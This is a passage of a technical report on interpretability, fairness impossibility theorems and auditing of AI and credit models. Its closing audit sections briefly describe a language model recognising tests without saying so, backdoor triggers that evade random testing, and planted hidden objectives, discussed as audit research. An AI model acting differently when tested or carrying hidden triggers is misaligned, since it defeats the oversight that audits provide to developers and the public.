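Even with faithfulness as the only criterion, a small circuit can be hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the problem of deciding whether a simple feedforward network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output. This problem is NP-complete for a single input, and for all inputs at once it belongs to a class that is probably harder. Limiting the network to a few layers does not help, and probably no fast method can guarantee a circuit only slightly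 larger than the smallest.

Counting the circuits is also hard, so someone who has found one has no efficient general way to learn how many others exist.

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish the smallest circuit from a minimal one, which stops working if we remove any one or more of its neurons. Testing the neurons one at a time cannot show that a circuit is minimal, because two neurons might cancel each other. The circuit would then fail if we removed one of them but work if we removed both. It is unknown whether a fast method can always find a minimal circuit, whatever its size.

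Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker goal that is easy to reach. Such a circuit preserves the network's output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change it. To find one, we can delete neurons from the whole network until the output changes, then put the last neuron back. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to this easier problem, which would help explain why its results vary so much. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives algorithms that provably find quasi-minimal or locally minimal circuits.

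These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. In any case, a developer who claims to have found the smallest circuit in a large network should have to explain how they know it is the smallest.

### Whether mechanistic axioms can conflict

No one seems to have published a theorem showing that axioms of mechanistic interpretation are incompatible. The 2025 and 2026 theorems discussed here show that too many interpretations satisfy the criteria, or that finding a good one takes too much computation. The conflict over strict minimality is a real incompatibility, but it concerns circuits and disappears under the usual definition.

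The four axioms of Palumbo and colleagues cannot conflict, because a network taken as its own interpretation satisfies them all without error. Proving a conflict would require adding a condition that the network itself fails, such as being readable. The theorems on description length suggest how to do this, but the conflict would then come from the length limit, regardless of how the network works inside.

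Unrestricted alignment maps make stability easy to achieve. By the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, a method could return the same algorithm for every network that solves the task and meets the other assumptions, and find a map that passes each time. Its interpretations would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about how the networks differ. In contrast, stability might conflict with other criteria if the argument of Caraker and colleagues about rankings extends to networks that learn different algorithms when retrained.

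With unrestricted maps, the test therefore has the same outcome whichever algorithm the network runs, so it is uninformative as well as unable to identify a unique algorithm. Sun and Toneva treat causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation and call for further theory to complement it. Looking for additional conditions makes sense because too many candidates pass the test.

### Restricting the map

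One such condition allows only simple maps, like rotations of the activations. This rules out the elaborate constructions in the proof, but it may also rule out the correct explanation, since networks seem to encode some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

Simple maps can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues call cases like the following "interpretability illusions". Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some fact about the input, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every normal input. The network computes its output elsewhere. A researcher takes an input with coordinates (−1, 0) and replaces its component along the diagonal with that of an input at (1, 0). The result is (0, 1).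 The second coordinate is now nonzero and changes the output, so the diagonal appears to encode the fact. Makelov and colleagues considered such findings unfaithful because they depend on a part of the activations that the rest of the network does not use.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Atticus Geiger, who also co-authored the original paper, replied that this does not make a finding false. An earlier layer could write a real feature along the diagonal while later layers read only the second coordinate. The first coordinate would then have no effect, but the network would still store the feature along the diagonal. The reply seems right, but researchers can check which case they have, because the second coordinate varies across normal inputs if the feature is real and does not vary in the illusion.

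That check is not always enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe false features that combine two directions a model may well use for unrelated purposes. In their main example, one direction separates sentences with masculine subjects from those with feminine subjects, and the other makes the next verb singular or plural. A map that joins the two makes it appear that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb. They prove that such a map exists, even among invertible linear maps, if the spread of same-gender sentences along the first direction is small enough relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

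In the language model Pythia-1B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced this effect. This would mislead nobody, because the model does not choose verbs by gender in ordinary sentences. The second case is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that such a model might compute a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The more flexible map could produce this change reliably, unlike rotations.

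Sutter and colleagues then examined the two dimensions that the map used. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. Deleting both dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.1 on average, so the model may use these two slightly. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not depend on them, but not proof, because backup components may have compensated.

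*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) characterizes the changes of coordinates that are guaranteed to preserve a causal abstraction. Researchers can use this result to determine how far they can alter the description of a correct interpretation while keeping it correct. However, the theory takes the abstraction as given, so it cannot identify the correct one.

### Simplicity and further tests

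Another response is to prefer the simplest interpretation that passes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a reason for this preference. Neural networks seem to favour compact solutions that generalize, so a short algorithm may be more likely to be the one that training produced. But simplicity does not always single out one interpretation, since all 159 mappings in the XOR experiment were already minimal.

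New inputs, where they exist, offer a better test. Suppose a child learns the task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If the child really compares each pair first, Geiger and colleagues expect the same method to work when arrows replace the faces. They describe a similar result for language models. Researchers who had located the variables a model used to decide whether a price lay between two others could better predict whether it would succeed on variants of the task, such as prices in another currency.

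Tests on new inputs would catch the alignment map that worked for one set of names and failed for another. They do not help with XOR, which has no new inputs, or with any two algorithms that give the same output for every input. A researcher has to intervene inside the network or see how it changes with further training to tell such algorithms apart.

### Whether one explanation is enough

Some researchers do not think an explanation needs to be unique. Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had used similar arguments against loose definitions of computation. Geiger and colleagues consider the conclusion harmless because a true claim about what a network implements can still be a poor explanation. A good explanation has to help its user predict what the network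 will do in new situations.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a more practical version of this view, which it attributes to Neel Nanda and colleagues. Under this approach, researchers should choose test tasks that represent their ultimate goal and judge a method by its results on those tasks. Two conflicting interpretations that work equally well would then be equally acceptable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this pragmatic approach alongside an "ambitious" one that aims for a complete understanding of the mechanism. A researcher with the ambitious aim cannot accept two incompatible accounts, since at most one can describe what the network really does.

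Whether uniqueness matters depends on what someone plans to do with the explanation. Either of two XOR algorithms will correctly predict the network's output. But suppose a bank's engineers find and delete a circuit that lets a model use postcodes. If a second circuit also lets it use them, the model will continue to do so. The engineers need to disable a set of neurons that includes at least one from every circuit capable of producing the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small such set is NP-hard too, so the engineers will usually have to retest the model after each deletion.

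## The parallel with fairness definitions

Fairness researchers discovered conflicts among their criteria before explanation researchers did, and lawmakers have had longer to respond to those conflicts. Their experience is a useful guide for writers of explanation standards, but only where the two problems are alike.

### The COMPAS dispute

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

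Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this was possible with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
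- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

The identity follows from counting. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the program has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. A PPV of 0.7 means three wrong high-risk labels for every seven correct ones.

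| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 240 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 171 | 103 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 34% | 15% |

The first three quantities determine the last row, so the program could equalize the false positive rates only by giving up equal PPV or equal FNR.

In Chouldechova's data, 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The gap ProPublica found was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

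### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who get a score of 0.6, for example, 60 percent reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
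- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

To see why, let x be the average score of a group's non-reoffenders and y the average score of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranging gives

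(1 − y)/x = (1 − p)/p.

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so p must be the same too. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where every score is exactly right and the ratio on the left is undefined.

Equal base rates make the conditions compatible but do not guarantee a useful score. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would satisfy all three conditions without distinguishing between people. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not avoid it.

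### Allowing small differences

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. The closer a score comes to meeting all three conditions, the closer the data must be to one of the two exceptions. This does not show how much room a realistic tolerance leaves for meeting all three, which *The Possibility of Fairness* set out to measure.

Suppose a regulator lets the PPV, FNR and FPR each differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. If the groups' base rates are 50% and 40%, a program can meet all three limits. For example, a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 25% in the first group give an FPR of 25%, while a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 20% in the second give an FPR of 23%. If the second group's base rate is 30% instead, its FPR falls to 15%, which is 10 points below the first group's. A more accurate program could still meet the limits at that base rate. Raising the PPVs to 90% and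 85% with the same FNRs would lower the FPRs to 8% and 6%.

The paper counts how many combinations of rates are possible across all pairs of base rates, with every rate rounded to a whole percentage. The number rises from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remain as long as the base rates differ by less than about 20 points. Dividing people by both race and sex usually makes this harder, because base rates differ at least as much between the smaller groups as between the larger ones.

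There is also a formula for the case where accuracy replaces the PPV. If the base rates differ by d and the tolerance is γ, the criteria are compatible for a share

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

of all pairs of false positive and false negative rates, provided that d is at least 2γ. A gap of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.05 give 75 percent. However, equal accuracy is a much weaker demand than an equal PPV. Even with no tolerance, two groups with the same error rates have equal accuracy whenever the false positive rate equals the false negative rate, whatever their base rates.

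Experiments on five real datasets gave mixed results. Predictions of long commutes in New York could meet the criteria across racial groups whose base rates differed by up to 21 percentage points, if the program selected between 5 and 55 percent of people. For one Ukrainian school test, no selection met the criteria across boys and girls, although their base rates differed by only 6 percentage points.

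Even the successes need careful interpretation, because they came from a solver that knew every outcome and could pick individuals to make the rates match. They show that a suitable set of people exists, but a program trained on the available features might be unable to find it.

### Keeping calibration and one error condition

Another way to weaken the criteria is to keep calibration and equalize only one type of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that this is sometimes possible. Their method randomly selects some people in the group with the more accurate scores and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which discards the information those scores held about each person.

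Suppose that non-reoffenders have an average score of 0.28 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 0.20 in a group with a base rate of 0.3. Giving everyone in the second group a score of 0.3 would raise its non-reoffenders' average to 0.30, so the method must replace 80 percent of the group's scores with 0.3 to raise that average to 0.28. The scores remain calibrated, but the gap between the two groups' reoffenders widens, because their average score falls from 0.53 to 0.35 in the second group and stays at 0.72 in the first.

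Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can achieve the same equality with fewer errors unless someone finds a better score for the group whose scores are less accurate. They find it troubling that coin tosses would decide whose information is used. If the average for the first group's non-reoffenders were 0.35, the method could not work, because no calibrated score that does at least as well as guessing can raise the second group's average above 0.30. They ran into this problem when they tried to equalize the average COMPAS scores of black and white non-reoffenders. They recommend collecting more or better data about the group with the less accurate scores.

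### Separate criteria for scores and decisions

COMPAS produces a score and a high- or low-risk label. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require calibration only for the score and equal error rates only for the label. The cutoff is the same for both groups, and was 0.54 in their COMPAS experiment.

A small example shows how this can work. Each person gets one of two scores, depending on their group and their label.

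| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of people labelled high risk | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Score of people labelled low risk | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |

All four scores are calibrated (to two decimals), and the cutoff of 0.54 separates the high scores from the low ones in both groups. The scores are consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues because the average score of non-reoffenders differs between the groups, at 0.38 in the first and 0.23 in the second. They are also consistent with Chouldechova's identity, since a high-risk label is right 75 percent of the time in one group and 56 percent in the other. Northpointe's criterion therefore fails for the labels, and anyone who reads only the label will misjudge what it means for at least one group.

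The method works only if, in each group, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend is at least the cutoff and the share of those labelled low risk who reoffend is below it. If the cutoff in the example were 0.6, the second group's high score would be too low. Better data make the conditions easier to meet. After finding that the actual COMPAS data met them, Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the differences in error rates while preserving calibration.

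They also tested a simulated lender that approves only people with at least about a 90 percent chance of repaying. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5 percent of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. Their method approved 72.7 percent in both groups and raised the lender's losses by about 3 percent. Leaving out sensitive features, a common practice, raised losses by 14 percent and reduced the approval rates to 60.3 percent for the more educated group and 51.8 percent for the less educated group.

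It may even be possible to change the base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) consider people who respond to the consequences of a classification when choosing whether to comply with a rule. An authority could set different fines for two groups so that both comply at the same rate, and then meet both Northpointe's and ProPublica's criteria. But two people with the same label might then pay different fines, which many people would consider more unfair.

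### Finite checklists

The results so far concern criteria that conflict. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair, even if the system meets all of them and the groups have equal base rates.

Suppose a bank's only fairness test is whether two groups have the same average credit score. Everyone in the first group scores 50, while half of the second group scores 0 and the other half 100. The averages are equal, but with a cutoff of 60 the bank approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. Adding a test that compares approval rates at 60 would leave other cutoffs unchecked.

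The proof represents the difference between the two groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. The vector is zero only if the groups' data have the same distribution. Each criterion tests one direction, and the system passes if the vector has no component in that direction. A list of m criteria covers at most m dimensions, so a nonzero vector can be perpendicular to every direction tested. The system then passes every criterion on the list but fails one that tests the vector's own direction.

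Adding well-chosen criteria reduces the largest difference that could remain. In the COMPAS data, two criteria were enough to make the remaining difference too small to measure, but they were the best possible choices for that data, not two of the familiar fairness definitions.

The theorem depends on a demanding idea of fairness, under which any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion. If one group has higher incomes, even a lottery that ignores income violates one of these criteria, though few people would call the lottery unfair for that reason. This objection is much weaker when the theorem is applied to a system's scores instead of its input data, but the scores may still violate a criterion that nobody has reason to care about. Someone who defines fairness as equal error rates at one fixed cutoff can check it with two comparisons. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge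 that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria.

The theorem implies that passing an audit checklist supports only the claims on that list. An auditor who finds that error rates match at one cutoff can report that finding, but not that the system is fair. This is an uninformativeness result, in the terms this report uses for explanations.

Incompatibility returns if the list is extended indefinitely. An infinite list can guarantee that scores have the same distribution in both groups, that they do so among people with the same outcome, or that each score means the same in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, any two of these three properties conflict unless the score is useless or perfect, and the first and third conflict even then.

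They also calculate how much unfairness a useful decision must allow. The gap between the groups' selection rates, plus the larger of the gaps in their true and false positive rates, must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group. In the two-score example above, this minimum is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.1. The error rates are equal there, so the whole 0.1 is a gap in selection rates, with 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other labelled high risk.

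### What institutions chose

American employment law had to choose among fairness criteria long before COMPAS. Matsui Smola and Smola trace the first incompatibility results to research on educational and employment tests, published by 1976. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* recounts. The guidelines are the source of the four-fifths rule, which treats a protected group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate.

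The four-fifths rule can conflict with the criteria in the COMPAS dispute. Suppose that 50 percent of one group's applicants would do a job well and 30 percent of another's. A hiring test with the PPV of 0.7 and FNR of 0.2 used earlier would select 57 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second. The ratio is 0.6, so the test fails the rule. A test with error rates of 25 percent in both groups would select 50 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second, which just passes.

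The agencies chose one criterion, but they use it only to trigger further inquiry. An employer whose test has an adverse impact must conduct a study to show that the test is related to the job, according to an article on Mondaq. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes a similar sequence in court: the plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparity. A test can therefore fail the rule and remain lawful. This procedure takes accuracy into account without requiring every criterion to hold at once.

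Choosing a criterion did not end the argument over values. In June 2026 the US Department of Justice issued an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for unequal results (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations in July. By August the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had proposed rescinding them (Maurer, *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, 2026).

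New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if it has been audited for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the measures that an audit must include: selection rates, scoring rates, median scores and impact ratios, for categories of race, sex and their combinations. An impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by that of the category with the highest rate. The law requires employers to disclose disparities but sets no minimum ratio.

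The several measures the city listed all compare how often groups succeed, and none of them tests whether the tool's assessments are correct. This avoids the conflict with error rates and calibration by leaving those criteria out. A tool that selected applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 but give the employer no information about the applicants.

Even within this limited aim, the measures can miss a disparity. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) showed with theoretical examples that the city's proposed metrics for numerical scores underestimate bias. A scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone tested. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the top 20 applicants all belong to one group. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top 20 will see nobody from the other group. Passing at one cutoff does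 not guarantee passing at any other, as the Pokémon theorem would lead us to expect.

The law also does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The two audits can give different results if managers override the tool. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. With so little enforcement, the law's record cannot show whether publishing impact ratios makes hiring fairer.

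### How far the analogy goes

The ways around the fairness theorems match the ways around impossibility theorems in general. Pleiss and colleagues drop an error condition, *The Possibility of Fairness* weakens the conditions, Penn and Patty create a special case in which the conditions are compatible, and Reich and Vijaykumar apply different criteria to different outputs. This last approach is much easier with explanations, because a bank must either approve or refuse an application but can give the applicant several explanations of the decision.

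Fokkema and colleagues proved that one attribution cannot always be both robust and a reliable guide to recourse. The bank could instead provide a robust attribution and a separate counterfactual that shows what to change. Likewise, it could give an applicant the deployed model's own ranking of features and give its supervisor an average ranking over many models, so that neither document has to meet all the criteria.

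Providing several explanations does not help with every conflict. If the full description of a model is too long to read, dividing it into ten short documents leaves just as much to read. A lender that can choose among explanations may also show each audience the most flattering one. The purpose of each explanation therefore has to be clear before anyone sees the results.

A deeper difference is that fairness criteria express rival values. ProPublica and Northpointe could agree on every number and still disagree about which kind of equality mattered. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A legislature can reasonably decide that equal selection rates matter most in hiring and equal error rates matter most in criminal justice.

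A legislature can choose a definition of fairness, but it cannot decide whether a model used an applicant's postcode. If changing the postcode alone would have reversed a refusal, any explanation in which the postcode played no part is false, however stable or simple it is. Someone still has to choose which claim to include in an explanation, but evidence about the model can then show whether that claim is true. A compromise between faithfulness and simplicity should therefore omit details or disclose its error rather than include a false claim about the model.

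Auditors also need different evidence to apply the two kinds of theorem. Before anyone builds a model, an auditor who knows the base rates can use Chouldechova's identity to calculate how large a fairness conflict will be. Most theorems about explanations show only that a conflict or failure occurs somewhere in a class of models, so the auditor has to examine the particular model. The closest parallel to a base rate is the flip rate that Caraker and colleagues measure for correlated features, and even measuring that requires training many models.

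Base rates are less reliable than this comparison suggests. The COMPAS figures depend on records of reoffending, and police may not detect or record crimes equally in every group. Changing the data can also hide a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues in which hiring data with artificially equalized base rates seemed to produce parity. A disparity of about 10 percent remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

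Allowing small violations of the criteria may also help less with explanations than with fairness. Small violations can reconcile fairness criteria when base rates are close, but letting a ranking be unfaithful to a few models does not remove Caraker and colleagues' conflict over interchangeable features. However, developers can choose a simpler model to explain, while they can rarely control base rates, such as how often different groups of a bank's applicants repay their loans.

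## What an auditor can check, and whether one set of axioms is enough

An auditor has to examine each model individually, and what they can find out depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes black-box access as choosing inputs and reading outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity, and outside-the-box access covers the training data, code and documents behind it. As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly had black-box access.

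### What each level of access allows

People who have received decisions from a bank have less than black-box access, because they can compare their results but cannot submit made-up applications.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| Decisions on a sample of real cases | Error rates and selection rates, but nothing about explanations |
| The same decisions with their explanations | Whether an explanation given to one person holds for similar people in the sample |
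| Free queries to the model and the explanation method | Robustness, recourse, faithfulness scores, and completeness if the model reports scores |
| Weights and activations | Circuits, interchange interventions and the four axioms for mechanistic interpretations |
| Training data and code | Stability |

Stability comes last because the weights describe only one trained model. To find out whether another training run would change the explanation, the auditor has to repeat the training or see the developer's other runs.

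*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system and the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee holds for a credit model that gives the same score whoever asks, but a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model's internal activity indicated that it took the situation for a test, although its output did not mention this. Casper and colleagues add that black-box auditors cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. Developers who know the tests can also correct the tested outputs without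 fixing the underlying fault.

### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

A bank's applicants could pool their decisions and explanations to check whether the explanations are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many people this would take. They treat a local explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule that should match the model there. For example, the bank might say that it refuses applicants with incomes from $30,000 to $35,000 and debt ratios above 40 percent. The explanation's local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor sets a threshold for this loss and estimates the share of explanations whose loss reaches it.

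The auditor sees a random sample of people, each with a decision and an explanation. If a region covers 1 percent of applicants, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 people from it, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. If it covers one applicant in a million, the sample will probably contain nobody from it besides the person whose explanation is being checked, and any rule can be made to fit one person.

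Combining a little evidence from each of many regions does not always help. Suppose that each region contains one other person from the sample and the threshold is 30 percent. If every explanation is wrong for 20 percent of its region, none reaches the threshold. If half of the explanations are wrong for 40 percent of their regions and the rest are always right, half reach it. In both situations, the auditor finds a disagreement in 20 percent of the regions. Two other people per region are enough to distinguish these situations, because the explanation is wrong about both people in 4 percent of regions in the first and 8 percent in the second. The proof constructs harder examples, in which the auditor cannot tell the situations apart even with several people per region.

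Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region and ε the error that the auditor will tolerate. The theorem in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* states that with no more than

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

people, where c₀ and c₁ are constants, every method of estimation fails at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. The number therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. A simple audit that tests the explanations from half of the sample on the decisions from the other half needs a number that also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely determines the difficulty.

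When data have many features, the region where an explanation is accurate can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the others. Each explanation draws a flat boundary inside a ball around the case being explained. For a case on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With twenty features, that is less than one person in a billion.

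Their theorem concerns the worst case, so their conclusion that groups of users can never be in a position to audit explanations is too strong as a general statement. They say that Anchors, a method that states ranges of feature values within which the decision mostly stays the same, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. The limit also depends on access, because an auditor who can query the model can invent applicants inside a small region instead of waiting for real ones, although the invented applicants have to be realistic for the measured loss to mean much.

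This kind of audit cannot check some explanations, such as Shapley values, because they do not come with a region in which they are supposed to hold, so the auditor has nothing to compare them with. An explanation can also pass the audit without being informative, since a region that contains only the applicant has no loss but provides no information beyond the decision.

### Explanations from a party with an interest in the result

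*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its decisions over the internet to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and blames their shoes. It proves that no single explanation can expose the lie. The company can decide with a model that uses a forbidden feature, then find a second model that ignores this feature but reaches the same decision for that person, and explain the second model instead. Such a model is easy to find, because half of all yes-or-no models that use only permitted features give the required answer for any one person.

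With a decision tree, the company can delete each test of a forbidden feature and keep the branch that the person followed. Suppose a bank refuses applicants over 60 who have no guarantor. It can tell a refused 62-year-old that the missing guarantor was the reason. But a 49-year-old with an otherwise identical application gets the loan, so comparing the two applications shows that age mattered.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted features but get different decisions. A model has such a pair if and only if it uses a forbidden feature. Finding one pair therefore proves that the model uses a forbidden feature, but proving that no pair exists may require testing every possible input.

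To see how rare incoherent pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a German credit dataset and swapped sensitive features between real customers. Swapping four features at once changed the decision in 4.25 percent of tests, and swapping only a combined field for sex and personal status changed it in 0.27 percent. At these rates, an auditor needs about 106 and 1,700 pairs, respectively, for a 99 percent chance of finding an incoherent one. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to 99.9 percent.) Le Merrer and Trédan take this as evidence that detection is hard, which is true for a customer, whom the company can block after too many queries. A regulator with a right to query the model could easily run 1,700 tests, though a model that discriminated much more rarely would be harder to catch.

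*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) is about settings where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused. The bank may not even need to lie, because it can choose the explanation method, that method's settings, the population with which it compares the applicant, and the exact model among many that are about equally accurate.

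Each choice can greatly change the explanation. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. In a constructed example with two groups, comparing a person only with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all of the SHAP attribution from one feature to another. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a case where they agreed.

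Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions. They add that even full access would not reveal a "correct" explanation, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. Their advice is sound for an examiner looking for discrimination. But applicants cannot run these tests, so they still need explanations, and some explanations make claims that are true or false. If the bank writes that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 10,000 euros more, an examiner can enter that income and check whether the model approves the loan.

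### Matching criteria to audit questions

| Audit question | What bears on it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a protected attribute? | Whether changing only that attribute ever changes a decision | Queries |
| Would a given change alter this decision? | Recourse, or Weak validity for a counterfactual | One query |
| Is the developer's account of a mechanism correct? | The four axioms with restricted maps, and tests on new inputs | Weights |
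| Is a harmful mechanism absent? | An account that leaves out no mechanism and holds for every input | Weights, and usually more checking than anyone can do |

The table omits the attribution axioms because a complete and linear attribution can assign zero to a feature that affects the decision. An auditor therefore cannot rely on such an attribution to answer either of the first two questions.

One incoherent pair proves that a model uses a protected attribute, and one query shows what a given change would do, but no single example can prove that a behavior is absent. An auditor who runs 3,000 random tests without a failure can report a 95 percent upper limit of about 0.1 percent on the failure rate. Now suppose someone has trained the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular string of ten lowercase letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so random tests will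 almost certainly miss it. The failure rate is tiny, but an attacker who knows the string can trigger the misbehavior at will.

An auditor with access to the weights can search more directly, but researchers mostly test their search methods on mechanisms they planted themselves. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which two language models were given three hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. The method found internal features that were on average 5 to 22 times as active when a model pursued these objectives as in control answers. Suppressing the features eliminated the behaviour. However, the researchers knew what they had planted and which prompts would bring it out, so the experiments do not show how often the method would miss an unknown objective.

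*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes a way to look for hidden triggers in a text classifier without access to its weights, using the explanations and quoted evidence the classifier gives for its answers. The paper covers four families of attack and offers no general guarantee. The defence is only partly effective when an attacker also disguises the explanations.

It is often easier to design a model so that it can't contain a mechanism than to prove that an existing model lacks it. For example, a bank that never gives its model the applicant's age can rule out direct use of age without inspecting the model, although the model may still infer age from other features.

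### One set of axioms for every audit

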